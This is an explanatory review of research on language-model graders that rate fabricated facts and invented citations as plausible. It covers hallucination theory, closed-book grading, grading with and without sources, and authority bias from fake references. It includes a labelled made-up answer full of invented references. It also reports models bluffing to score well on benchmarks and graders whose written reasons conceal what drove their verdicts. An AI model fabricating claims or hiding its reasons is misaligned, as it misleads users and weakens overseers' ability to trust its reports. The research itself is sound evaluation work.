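# LLM graders that rate fabricated facts and citations as plausible

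## What a fabricated claim is and why it looks believable

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Its answers read fluently whether or not they are true, and some contain names, dates, findings or references that the model made up. Researchers usually call these errors hallucinations. Nobody can check millions of answers by hand, so developers and researchers often have a language model check them, sometimes the same model that wrote them.

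The generator is the model that writes an answer. A grader is a language model that reads an output and decides whether it is correct; many papers call it a "judge". A fabrication is a claim, name, quotation or reference that the generator made up and that matches nothing in the world or in the record. The word does not imply intent to deceive.

### Four errors in one answer

The following answer is made up for illustration. Imagine that someone has asked a model for recent research on why language models invent things.

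> Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* in *Nature* in April 2026. Their experiment used SimpleQA, a test of 2,750 factual questions. Researchers debated the result at that year's Methods in Intelligent Human conference. Smith and Doe's "Deep learning techniques for avatar-based interaction in virtual environments", an early account of the problem, appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems* in 2021. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (Zhao, Tang and Qian, 2026) showed that most references from language models do not support the claims beside them.

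The opening sentence is true. Every sentence after it contains an error, each of a different kind.

SimpleQA is a real benchmark with 4,326 questions, so giving a different count is a false statement about a real thing. Ignorance is not the only cause of such errors. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fit two similar scientists, added one fact that ruled out one of them, and asked models to choose. When the options were bare names, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting. Many of the errors came from models that answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts in isolation. In one example, the description is of a physicist who did not formulate special relativity, but a model may still pick Einstein over Fermi because the phrase "special relativity" is so strongly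 associated with Einstein.

Jung and Gonen (2026) invented the name "Methods in Intelligent Human" for *PhantomBench* by joining "Methods in", a common opening for conference names, to a rarer fragment from the same category. They searched a corpus of 3.4 billion documents and kept only names with no matches. The lack of matches is good evidence that the named entities don't exist, but not quite proof, since a web search on a subset of the invented names flagged 4.6% as existing.

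*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) lists the Smith and Doe article among the fabricated citations in papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The journal is real, but the volume contains no such article, and the original citation also had a fabricated link and DOI (an article's permanent identifier). The names "John Smith and Jane Doe" might have made a reviewer suspicious, but other fabricated citations are harder to spot because much of their material is real. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) uses the term "chimeric reference" for a citation that combines plausible parts, some from real publications, but matches no actual publication. One example has the identifier of a real 2023 paper by Madaan and colleagues, an invented author list, and the real title with the words "with GPT-4" added.

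A careless reference is different from a fabricated one. *CiteAudit* (2026) counts a reference as hallucinated only if no authoritative source matches all its essential details, and it treats incomplete entries and formatting errors separately. Similarly, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) does not count a reference that omits the authors or venue as fabricated if the remaining details are correct and a reader can identify the work.

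The last sentence of the example cites a real paper, with the right authors, year and title, for a claim that it does not contain. Anyone who looked up the paper would find it and might not check further. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) calls this error "content corruption" and places it at the highest of three levels of severity and difficulty of detection. Zhao and colleagues tested whether references from language models exist, but state that they did not check whether an existing reference supports the claim.

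### Why the inventions fit

A generator produces the text that usually appears in a given place. A technical journal's name tends to appear with certain title vocabulary, a certain style of author list and a certain DOI prefix. A model can learn these patterns from real references and follow them all even when no article exists, so each field looks right on its own although the combination is false. When Zhao and colleagues inspected bad citations by hand, they found real venues paired with titles those venues never published, surnames from the right field in combinations that match no paper, DOIs with valid syntax that lead nowhere, and titles that nearly paraphrase real ones.

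Models also invent details about events. When Jung and Gonen asked for the location of the "Delta Air train crash", another of their invented entities, Google's Gemma 3 12B model placed it in North Tarrytown, New York, and gave the disaster an alternative name. Models fabricate more often when a question implies that its subject exists, as questions about meaning or place do. Across six models, 33.4% of answers supplied content when the question was what an invented concept means, compared with 16.2% when the question was whether it exists.

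*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the best-known explanation of why models invent a missing detail instead of leaving it out. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the real date is in autumn. Three popular models also gave three different titles for Kalai's dissertation, all of them wrong. One was "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", which sounds right for a researcher in that field.

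Their argument connects writing with checking. Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the text that a model learns from and half plausible errors picked at random. Now use the generator to sort the pile: a statement counts as valid if the generator gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (valid statements ÷ erroneous statements) − δ

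Here δ measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the generator gives to statements above the threshold and their total probability in the source text. Standard next-word training pushes this gap towards zero. The ratio of right answers to wrong ones is also small when there are many ways to be wrong. A birthday, for example, has 364 wrong dates and one right one. So a calibrated model that cannot tell true statements from false ones on some subject will write falsehoods about it.

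Sorting doesn't work for what they call arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling rules from examples, but a person's name and career don't reveal their date of birth. To estimate how many such facts a model will lack, they use a method due to Alan Turing, in which the share of observations in a sample that occur exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be something new. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from next-word training should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. Simulations by Miao and Kearns, summarised in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), support this prediction.

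A model could say "I don't know" instead of fabricating, but Kalai and colleagues argue that later training and testing discourage that answer. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an admission of ignorance, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Four of the ten benchmarks they surveyed use language models as graders. This can make the problem worse, because they warn that such graders may occasionally score an incorrect bluff as correct.

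Rarity cannot be the whole explanation. References appear on authors' web pages, in CVs and in other papers' bibliographies, so few should appear only once in training text, yet models invent them often. In the *Nature* version of the argument, Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks are worse than databases at storing titles. Rarity also explains invented medical codes poorly. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) compares how common a clinical concept is in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries with how often models invent a code for it, and reports a correlation of only −0.04. This test is indirect, because doctors may write "heart failure" thousands of times without ever writing its code number, and the summaries are not the models' training text, but it suggests that models can invent details even about common subjects.

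### Why a grader may accept them

Plausibility is almost no evidence that an arbitrary fact is true. Without a record to check, 15 June is as plausible a birthday as any other date. Human readers face the same difficulty. Jung and Gonen had two fluent English speakers rate the plausibility of invented technical terms and rare real ones, and found no significant difference. The raters also found invented entities, such as conferences and events, about as plausible as real ones, though noticeably less specific.

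A grader that works from memory needs to have stored a fact to tell it from a plausible invention, and its storage is limited. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, treat the task as a membership test, which decides whether a claim belongs to the set of known facts. They work out the least memory required per fact when true facts are very sparse among plausible claims. For a grader that accepts every fact and a share ε of non-facts, this minimum is log₂(1/ε) bits per fact. Accepting only one non-fact in a thousand thus takes about 10 bits per fact, and each further bit halves the share. If there are a million possible inventions for every real reference, a grader with that error rate still accepts a thousand inventions per real reference.

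In theory, a model with limited memory best minimises the usual training loss by giving high confidence to all facts and giving each non-fact either zero confidence or exactly the confidence of a fact. The non-facts it wrongly accepts therefore get the same confidence as facts, and a stricter threshold cannot separate them. Guo and Li observed this tendency in small models that they trained on random strings and in larger ones that they tuned on book numbers (ISBNs). *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that, for facts without reusable structure, telling true from false reduces to memorising which are true. Both results describe an idealised world, and real claims usually have some structure that a grader can exploit, such as the slightly odd match between Smith and Doe's article and its journal. But the theory explains why more careful reasoning alone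 should not be expected to show whether a stated birthday is correct.

A grader's error rate does not determine which non-facts it accepts. If two graders made independent errors and each accepted one non-fact in a thousand, both would accept a given non-fact only once in a million. The model that generates a claim and the model that grades it are unlikely to be that independent. An obituary printed once in one newspaper is rare in every large collection of web text, so both models probably lack it. Both have also learned what a journal article looks like from much the same journals, so the features that led the generator to produce a reference also make it look plausible to the grader. How much the errors of real models overlap has to be measured.

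### Counting what a grader catches

The audit by Zhao and colleagues provides real counts for the arithmetic. Their checker looked up references in two scholarly databases and was not a language model, but the same measures apply. It labelled each reference "existing", "unresolved" or "fabricated", and the researchers then checked 100 by hand. The table omits the 18 they could not settle and counts only "fabricated" as a flag.

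| | Really fabricated | Genuine |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 29 | 2 |
| Not flagged | 16 | 35 |
| Total | 45 | 37 |

Recall is the share of fabrications that the checker flags, 29 of 45 (64%). The miss rate is the remainder, 36%. The false alarm rate is the share of genuine items that the checker flags, 2 of 37 (5%). Precision is the share of all flags that are correct, 29 of 31 (94%).

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of fabrications among all items checked. Here it is 45 of 82, or 55%, because the researchers drew roughly equal numbers from each of the program's three labels. If only one reference in a hundred were fabricated, and recall and the false alarm rate stayed the same, precision would fall to about 11%. Among 10,000 references, the checker would catch 64 of the 100 fabrications and wrongly flag about 535 of the 9,900 genuine ones.

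Plain accuracy isn't useful at this base rate, because a grader that approved everything would be right 99% of the time. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging recall with the share of genuine items left unflagged. For the table, it is the average of 64% and 95%, or about 0.80. A grader that approves everything or flags everything scores 0.5, the same as chance.

All these figures depend on the checker's threshold for flagging a reference. All 16 missed fabrications were labelled "unresolved". Flagging those references too raises recall to 100% but triples the false alarm rate to 16%. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a detector scores a random error as more suspect than a random correct answer, with ties counting as half, and 0.5 is again chance. Ranking the three labels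 from "existing" to "fabricated" gives this checker an AUROC of 0.94, even though flagging only the references labelled "fabricated" misses more than a third of the fabrications.

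## Grading from the grader's own knowledge

The checker that Zhao and colleagues tested could look up references in databases. In closed-book grading, a language model is given a question and an answer, and checks the answer for errors without a source, search results or a reference answer. This takes one model call and can be applied to any subject, so it is an obvious first thing to try.

### Asking for a verdict

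A grading prompt usually contains the question, the answer, an instruction to judge accuracy and a format for the verdict. It may also include a reference answer, but closed-book grading leaves this out. *No Free Labels* (2025) examines the effects of including one. The verdict can be one word, a list of errors or a rating. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), graders rate answers from 1 (a clear falsehood or misconception) to 5 (fully truthful and not misleading). They are instructed to assess factual quality, not style, length or tone.

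Ratings like these are unstable. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 graders on responses to 5,000 prompts and found that scores changed from run to run and bunched near the top of the scale, because most responses look strong in isolation. The graders rated general quality, not just truth. One remedy the paper evaluates is to ignore the written rating and use the probability that the grader assigns to the word "yes".

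An older version of this idea is P(True), from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic. A model answers a question, then receives the question and its answer and labels the answer true or false. The score is the probability it gives to "true", so 0.7 should mean a 70% chance of being right. Kadavath and colleagues reported encouraging results on a range of tasks, and better ones when the model also saw several of its other attempts at the question.

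A well-calibrated score can still be useless for finding errors. Suppose 30% of the answers in a set are right and a grader gives every answer a P(True) of 0.3. The grader's calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives right and wrong answers the same score.

### Answering the question again

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, propose a simple model of what a closed-book grader does: it works out its own answer and accepts the one in front of it if the two match. Let c be the chance that the grader's own answer is right. It then accepts a right answer with probability c. It accepts a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake, and ρ is the chance of that. This gives

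AUROC = ½ (1 + c − ρ)

which, for a grader that only accepts or rejects, is also its balanced accuracy. Take a grader that knows 60% of the answers, whether or not the generator got them right. If it never makes the generator's mistakes, it scores 0.80. If all its mistakes are the same as the generator's, ρ is 0.4 and it scores 0.60. When ρ is at least as large as c, the grader does no better than chance, however much it knows.

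If the grader's mistakes fall at random among k possible answers, the formula gives a score above chance only when c is greater than 1/k, the rate of a blind guess. In free text, k is huge, so random mistakes almost never coincide. But the grader and generator have learned much the same patterns, so fabrications are not random, and the random case gives only an upper bound on the score.

The measurements mostly fit the prediction. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet grade answers from Claude Haiku, a smaller model in the same family. On research mathematics questions with five options, Sonnet itself answered 27% correctly, barely above the 20% expected from guessing, and its AUROC as a grader was 0.49. On factual questions, it answered 57% correctly and its AUROC was 0.74, just under the predicted ceiling of 0.78. Four graders from other developers also scored far better on the factual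 questions (0.67 to 0.80) than on the mathematics (0.31 to 0.57). In one case, Haiku exceeded the predicted ceiling, scoring 0.79 as a grader on graduate-level science questions when the ceiling was 0.69. Chen and colleagues suggest that question difficulty inflated the score, or that seeing a worked answer made Haiku more competent than it was alone.

Differences in question difficulty can inflate any AUROC of this kind. Generators get easy questions right more often, so a grader that reacts only to how hard a question looks will score above chance. Sonnet's AUROC on factual questions fell from 0.86 to 0.74 when Chen and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to the same question.

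The model doesn't cover errors that a grader can find without solving the problem, such as a wrong unit or one bad step in a proof. A grader can't detect a made-up birthday or page number without knowing the correct one.

### Recognising an unfamiliar name

A model that cannot recall the right answer may still detect that a name is unfamiliar. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) looked for this signal inside Google's Gemma 2 models using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features. Some features responded to films, cities, songs and athletes that the model could recall facts about, and others responded to those it could not. The researchers could make a model refuse questions about a familiar entity, or invent details about an unfamiliar one, by artificially strengthening these features.

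Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declined to answer by default, and "known entity" features switched that default off. Both studies examined models that were answering questions, but a grader has the same kind of mechanism and could in principle use the signal to flag an invented conference.

A grader may recognize the names in a claim without being able to tell whether the claim is true. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave the title of a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. They attributed this to the familiar name suppressing the model's refusal, even though the model could not recall a paper. A grader that relied on familiarity would pass this answer for the same reason, because the author and title are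 both familiar. It would also tend to pass chimeric references, which are built from real parts. A genuine workshop that met once in 1994 may look as unfamiliar as an invented one, so a grader that flags every unfamiliar name will raise false alarms about obscure but real things.

Graders also accept wholly invented names. Jung and Gonen found that models fabricated more often when a question implied that an invented thing existed. A grading prompt implies much the same, because it presents the name inside a finished answer. Asking a grader about each name separately might therefore catch more inventions than asking whether the whole answer is correct, though Jung and Gonen tested question answering, not grading.

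### The same graders with and without the source

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) reports the largest direct comparison. It used seven public benchmarks covering retrieved answers, summaries, dialogue, translation, instruction following and arithmetic. Both graders used the same model and instructions. One received only the output, sometimes with the question, while the other also received the material that the output had to be consistent with, such as a source document.

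In one of their examples, the generator was asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. It had three retrieved passages and replied that they did not answer the question. A grader that was given only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the same grader was also given the passages, it pointed out that one of them included a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

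LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document, provides the clearest evidence. On 1,100 of these claims, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had balanced accuracies between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini, but the three models' scores without the document differed by at most 0.022.

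RAGTruth, in which annotators marked the errors in answers based on retrieved passages, shows the same ordering. On F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, Opus scored 0.217 without the source and Gemini scored 0.336 with it. Without the source, the three graders flagged 73–80% of the text of answers that contained no errors.

These benchmarks mostly test whether a claim agrees with a particular document rather than whether it is true. A grader may correctly judge that a claim is true and still be unable to determine whether an article it hasn't seen supports it. Poor scores without the source therefore result partly from the task's design, and they overstate how badly a closed-book grader would do on well-known facts.

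A set of factual questions from the HaluEval benchmark comes closer to ordinary fabrication, because it pairs correct answers with plausible false ones. Gemini scored 0.645 when it saw the question and answer, and 0.852 when it also saw the relevant knowledge. Removing the question unexpectedly raised the score from 0.645 to 0.790. Gemini flagged 54% of the correct answers when it saw the question, and 20% when it didn't. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question prompted Gemini to produce its own answer and grade against it, but they could not isolate the cause because the two prompts also differed in wording. Another possibility is that the benchmark's false answers read differently from its true ones, which would let a grader sort them by style.

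### What an output cannot carry

Kumar and colleagues explain the gap with an argument from information theory. A generator might write "the passages do not give a cost", which is right if the passages contain no price and wrong if they do. A grader that sees only this sentence has the same input in both cases, so it has no basis for giving different verdicts, however well it reads the sentence. This is an instance of the data-processing inequality, the result that processing a message cannot add information about its source.

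The argument is airtight only for a grader that knows nothing else. A real one has a second channel, its training. Writing W for the facts, Y for the output, K for what the grader has learned and V for its verdict, the inequality becomes

I(W; V) ≤ I(W; Y, K)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. If the sentence is "Paris is the capital of Italy", K settles the matter. If it concerns a passage fetched from a private database that morning, K adds almost nothing. Most fabricated names and references lie somewhere between these two. Kumar and colleagues call the second channel "partial and unreliable", and they accept that three similar scores from three graders do not establish a limit on what a better-informed model could do.

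Their data support the argument's main qualitative consequence. Before scoring, they coded 49 categories of error by where the evidence lies. Seeing the source raised recall by 21 points on average where the evidence lay wholly outside the output, and lowered it by 10 points where the output contained the evidence. The correlation between the location of the evidence and the change in recall was 0.65, or 0.58 without two sets of translations in which seeing the source made the grader worse.

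Checking an answer for internal contradictions did not make up for the missing source. When Kumar and colleagues added such a check on RAGTruth, recall fell from 65% to 30%, although false alarms also fell. The errors contradicted the source but not the rest of the answer. A carefully fabricated biography would also be internally consistent.

Several other experiments varied the source itself:

- A wrong document was worse than none in one respect. With another question's source, the grader raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer, up from 12.4 with no source.
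- Burying the right source among up to ten irrelevant documents cost only 2 to 5 points of recall.
- The three source sentences nearest each claim, about 11% of the text, preserved 98% of the recall that the full source gave, with slightly more false alarms.
- Numbering the sentences and requiring a citation for each complaint cut false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer.
- Asking the grader to restate a long source before judging lowered balanced accuracy from 0.700 to 0.665.
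- A small model trained only to test whether one text follows from another matched the language model on RAGTruth when a program organised its results into a graph. It was close to chance on summaries, where it treated paraphrases as unsupported.

Some of these RAGTruth figures depend on a second language model that matched the errors the grader reported to the marked errors. Under a stricter matching rule, seeing the source no longer improves overall recall. The LLM-AggreFact results and the F1 scores do not depend on that step, so they deserve more weight.

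Kumar and colleagues wrote down 37 predictions, containing 83 testable clauses, before running their experiments. Of the 81 clauses they tested, 32 met the stated threshold and 49 failed, three of them with a clear effect in the opposite direction, although 50 of the 81 results pointed the predicted way. Nearly all attempts to predict individual results from information-theoretic quantities failed. They kept the predictions in a private repository without an outside timestamp, so readers cannot confirm when they were written, but the 60% failure rate makes it unlikely that they were invented to support the theory. The results gave good support to the contrast between graders with and without the source, but little to the wider theory, which treats a grader as a kind of control system.

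### When a system acts on the verdict

Developers often feed a grader's criticisms back to the generator and have it revise. Kumar and colleagues tested one round of this on three benchmarks and scored the revisions automatically, without a language model as the final grader. The table shows the share of requirements met or answers correct when Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied the feedback.

| | Instruction following | Factual questions | Arithmetic |
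|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Feedback without the source | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Told only to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Feedback with the source | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Perfect feedback | 90% | 81% | 91% |

The uninformed feedback on instruction following led the generator to fix 90 requirements and break 331. Without any feedback, it fixed 98 and broke 56. The grader had wrongly complained about 185 of the 331 broken requirements, and the rest were side effects of other edits. In a separate three-round run, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

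The grader in that test saw neither the user's request nor the requirements, a harsher condition than closed-book grading. In the factual test, the grader saw the question and lacked only the source. The loss there was 3.7 points, which was smaller and about the same as the loss from simply telling the generator to revise. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the grader, uninformed feedback lowered the score on the factual questions by 7.3 points and informed feedback raised it by 15.7. Uninformed feedback therefore did harm with both graders, but the benefit of seeing the source depended heavily on the grader.

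Chen and colleagues saw similar damage when a grader decided which rewritten instructions an AI system should keep. On mathematics, where the grader's AUROC was 0.43, the system finished at 24% correct, compared with 35% when the choice was random. Each method was run twice.

### Adding a reference answer

A grader that is given the correct answer can compare against it instead of relying on recall. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) measured the difference this makes on 755 questions about a type of solar cell, such as what the median efficiency is across a set of published devices. A program computed the correct answers from 45,441 records. Six systems built on the open model Qwen3-14B produced 4,530 answers, about 80% of them wrong. Each cell in the table below gives the miss rate, then the false alarm rate.

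| Grader | Question and answer only | With retrieved passages | With the correct answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% / 31% | 9% / 33% | 0.1% / 2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 46% / 41% | 30% / 41% | 10% / 17% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58% / 22% | 26% / 45% | 17% / 7% |

Retrieved passages barely helped Opus, because eight passages cannot confirm a median over hundreds of papers. Opus missed 11% of wrong answers overall, but the rate depended on which system produced them. It missed 6–11% of those from text-based systems and 46.6% of those from a system that queried a database. The database system's typical mistake was to use a mean instead of a median or a filter that let in the wrong devices, so its wrong answers were specific, well-phrased numbers with no visible error.

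The open graders failed on answers written from memory. One of the six systems was Qwen3-14B without retrieval, which got only 4.2% of its answers right and made up more than any other system. As a closed-book grader, Qwen3-14B accepted 67.9% of its own errors, and Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3% of the same errors. Both graders ranked this system the best of the six.

Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found the same leniency in three languages. Their graders tended to give wrong answers too much credit, and adding a reference reversed as many as 85% of verdicts in some settings. Where they had human annotations, the changes generally brought the graders closer to the human verdicts. They recommend testing a grader with references on a sample before using it without them.

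This leniency seems to conflict with the results of Kumar and colleagues, whose graders flagged far too much. The prompts may explain some of the difference. Kumar and colleagues gave their graders a list of error types and, for free-text reports, counted a complaint if it appeared in any of three attempts. A grader that cannot tell correct content from errors has to favour either accepting or flagging, and a prompt that asks for defects probably pushes it towards flagging.

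A reference works best when a question has one right answer. On HaluEval's factual questions, Kumar and colleagues found a balanced accuracy of 0.919 when the grader was given the reference answer, 0.852 when it was given the underlying knowledge, and 0.645 when it was given neither. Part of the reference answer's advantage is mechanical, because a correct answer repeats it.

With news summaries, the reference made grading worse. Many different summaries of an article can be accurate, but the grader treated facts missing from the human-written reference as errors. With only a reference summary, the grader's balanced accuracy was 0.552, no better than the 0.565 it reached with neither reference nor article. Adding the reference to the full article lowered balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618 and raised the false alarm rate from 31% to 70%. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*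 (2026) describes the same weakness in short answers, where graders mark down correct answers that the references omit. Averaging several graders does not help, because they all use the same incomplete references.

A grader may also override the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with false ones and told 13 graders to judge by the reference. In one example, the question is who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The correct answer is Shere Khan, but the reference and the answer being graded both name the actor Bing Russell, so a grader that follows its instructions should accept the answer. When the false reference was a random entity of the right type, GPT-4o accepted matching answers only 14% to 43% of the time across four sets of questions, while GPT-5 accepted them at least 98% of the time.

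The failures were worse when the grader's own knowledge was stronger. They were also worse when the false reference was a famous person, and milder for facts that change quickly. Larger models were not consistently better. Telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. Step-by-step reasoning helped when the false reference was plausible. When the false reference was random, step-by-step reasoning made the failures worse on three of the four question sets, because it let the model draw on its own knowledge.

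A fact-checking grader does little harm by overriding a false reference. The danger is that it might override a correct one when its own answer is wrong, and so accept a mistake it shares with the generator. Lee and colleagues collected questions that each grader had answered wrongly, then compared grading against the true reference with grading against the grader's own wrong answer. Accuracy was nearly the same in both conditions. Models are probably less confident in the answers they get wrong, which would make them more likely to accept a correct reference.

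## How invented citations change a grader's verdict

A closed-book grader cannot check whether a cited source exists. Authority bias is the tendency to give a statement more credit because it cites or seems to come from an authoritative source. A grader with this bias would be less likely to catch a false claim when the generator invents a source for it.

### Wrong answers with invented sources

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested for this bias with 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Each question came with a correct answer and a wrong one. A language model added fabricated citations and academic phrasing to the wrong answer, with instructions to leave its claim unchanged. The grader then had to pick the correct answer from the two, so guessing would score 0.5.

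One question is what happens if you leave a phone charging past 100%. The correct answer is that nothing in particular happens. The wrong answer is that phones die, which "Sokolov et al." supposedly documented in a 2021 paper.

Claude Opus 4.6 picked the correct answer 78.8% of the time, and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, did so 71.2% of the time. Google's Gemma 4 26B scored 51.0%, about the same as guessing. All three were prompted to focus on factual correctness and avoid any bias.

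These scores do not isolate the effect of the citation, because the rewriting also made the correct answers less convincing. In one pair, the correct answer says there is no link between the MMR vaccine and autism but ends with "not totally sure though". A grader that picks the other answer may be reacting to the invented citation, the doubtful tone or both. Yin and colleagues give no scores for the original pairs, which would have shown how many questions the graders got wrong before the rewriting.

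Another of their tests, also based on TruthfulQA, works as a rough control. Its wrong answers sounded certain and cited nothing, while its correct answers were meant to sound hesitant. The three graders scored between 0.924 and 0.990. Tone alone therefore probably doesn't explain the much lower scores in the citation test. The invented sources and the academic language around them probably caused much of the difference.

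### Warnings and self-critique

Yin and colleagues tried three remedies. First, they added a warning to the grading prompt that described authority bias and explained that fake or unverifiable references do not make an answer more correct. It also told the grader not to penalise an answer for lacking citations or sounding unsure. Second, they had the grader critique itself by giving a verdict, analysing whether authority bias had influenced it, and then deciding again. Third, they used a separate 8-billion-parameter model as the critic. Its developers had trained it to detect four other biases, but not authority bias.

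| Grader | Ordinary prompt | Warning | Self-critique | Separate critic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.788 | 0.906 | 0.844 | 0.812 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.712 | 0.828 | 0.824 | 0.776 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.510 | 0.748 | 0.656 | 0.618 |

The warning worked best for every grader, though for gpt-oss it beat self-critique by only two questions in 500. The warning corrected 62 of Claude's 106 errors and, judging by the overall score, introduced three new ones. Self-critique corrected 28 and introduced none.

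Self-critique often failed even though the critic had identified the problem. In one example, the question was what link Andrew Wakefield's *Lancet* paper on autism confirmed. Claude chose the answer that Wakefield had documented a link between vaccination and autism. As critic, it then wrote that the paper was fraudulent and confirmed no link, but it still judged the verdict unbiased because the chosen answer addressed the question more directly. Yin and colleagues describe this pattern as typical, although the example is awkward because Wakefield's paper is real and did report such a link.

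The critic's instructions probably contributed. They told the critic to judge whether the verdict was biased, to require clear evidence of bias, and to treat ambiguous cases as unbiased. A critic following them can detect that an answer is false and still have no grounds to object. Asking whether the chosen answer is true might work better, although a closed-book grader would again have to rely on memory alone. Self-preference does not seem to be the problem, since Claude scored 0.838 when the prompt described the verdict as its own and 0.834 when the prompt attributed it to another model.

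Neither a critic nor a person can rely on a grader's written reasons to reveal the bias. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached made-up labels to pairs of answers and swapped them. Labelling one factual answer as from 2025 and the other as from 1950 shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points towards the newer label, yet none of its explanations mentioned the dates. Graders also favoured answers labelled as an expert's, but almost never gave that as a reason.

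Naming the bias helps. Claude scored 0.808 when the critic looked for "any systematic bias", only two points above the ordinary prompt. It scored 0.844 when the critic received definitions of seven biases, including authority bias, and also when the critic was given only authority bias by name.

These results don't establish whether the warning made Claude better at judging facts or only more averse to citations. The answer with the citation was always wrong, so a grader that rejected every cited answer would score 1.0. The warning also told graders not to mark down answers that sound unsure, and the correct answers had been rewritten to sound unsure. A fair test would put citations on correct answers as often as on wrong ones.

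Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) also tested remedies in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*. Five models averaged 0.55 accuracy on unaltered multiple-choice chemistry questions. Adding a statement from a supposed authority in favour of a wrong option cut this to 0.39. A warning raised it to 0.53, an instruction to reflect on possible bias to 0.55, and five worked examples to 0.51.

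The averages hide large differences. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 0.51 to 0.20 and recovered only to 0.24 with the warning, but reached 0.43 with the worked examples. Self-reflection did at least as well as the warning here, perhaps because it differed from the self-critique above. Wang and colleagues told the model in advance to check its reasoning as it went, so it did not have to reconsider a verdict it had already given.

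### True claims with invented sources

Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, separately varied whether a claim was true and whether its citation was real. Their benchmark, AuthorityBench, uses 110,282 true and false claims from four existing datasets on general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Each claim comes with either a real citation or an invented one. The models also saw the claims without a citation, for comparison.

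Seven models responded to these prompts, four of them to a sample of 15,000. An eighth model, which had the correct labels, decided whether each response contained an error. The seven had to accept true claims and dispute false ones, which takes much the same ability as grading, although they were not formally acting as graders.

| Model | Errors on true claims with an invented citation | Rise over no citation (points) | Effect of an invented citation on false claims |
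|---|---:|---:|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.8% | 22.3 | More suspicious |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 37.3% | 19.6 | More suspicious |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 15.0 | More suspicious |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.7% | 10.2 | More accepting |
| Phi-4 Mini | 40.6% | 3.8 | More accepting |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.1% | 3.7 | More accepting |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.3% | 3.2 | Little change |

The three models whose errors on true claims rose most were also the three whose errors on false claims fell, by 6.5 to 13.9 points. Citations seem to have made these models more likely to reject any claim, true or false. A grader that reacted this way would catch more fabrications but also reject more true claims. Phi-4 Mini and the two Gemma models got worse on both kinds of claim, although their errors on false claims rose by at most 4.6 points.

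An invented source can therefore count against a claim as well as for it. This makes the limitation of the warning test matter more, because a warning about fake citations could cause a grader that already rejects some true claims to reject more of them.

Real citations also increased errors on true claims in six of the seven models. For GPT 5.4 mini, errors rose by 15.6 points with real citations and 19.6 with invented ones. But in AuthorityBench, a citation is "real" if the publication exists, even if it doesn't support the claim, and half of all citations came from a different field than the claim. The general knowledge claims had no academic citations of their own, so Khurana and colleagues used citation details from the other three fields. A true claim about an actor could therefore appear with the details of a medical article.

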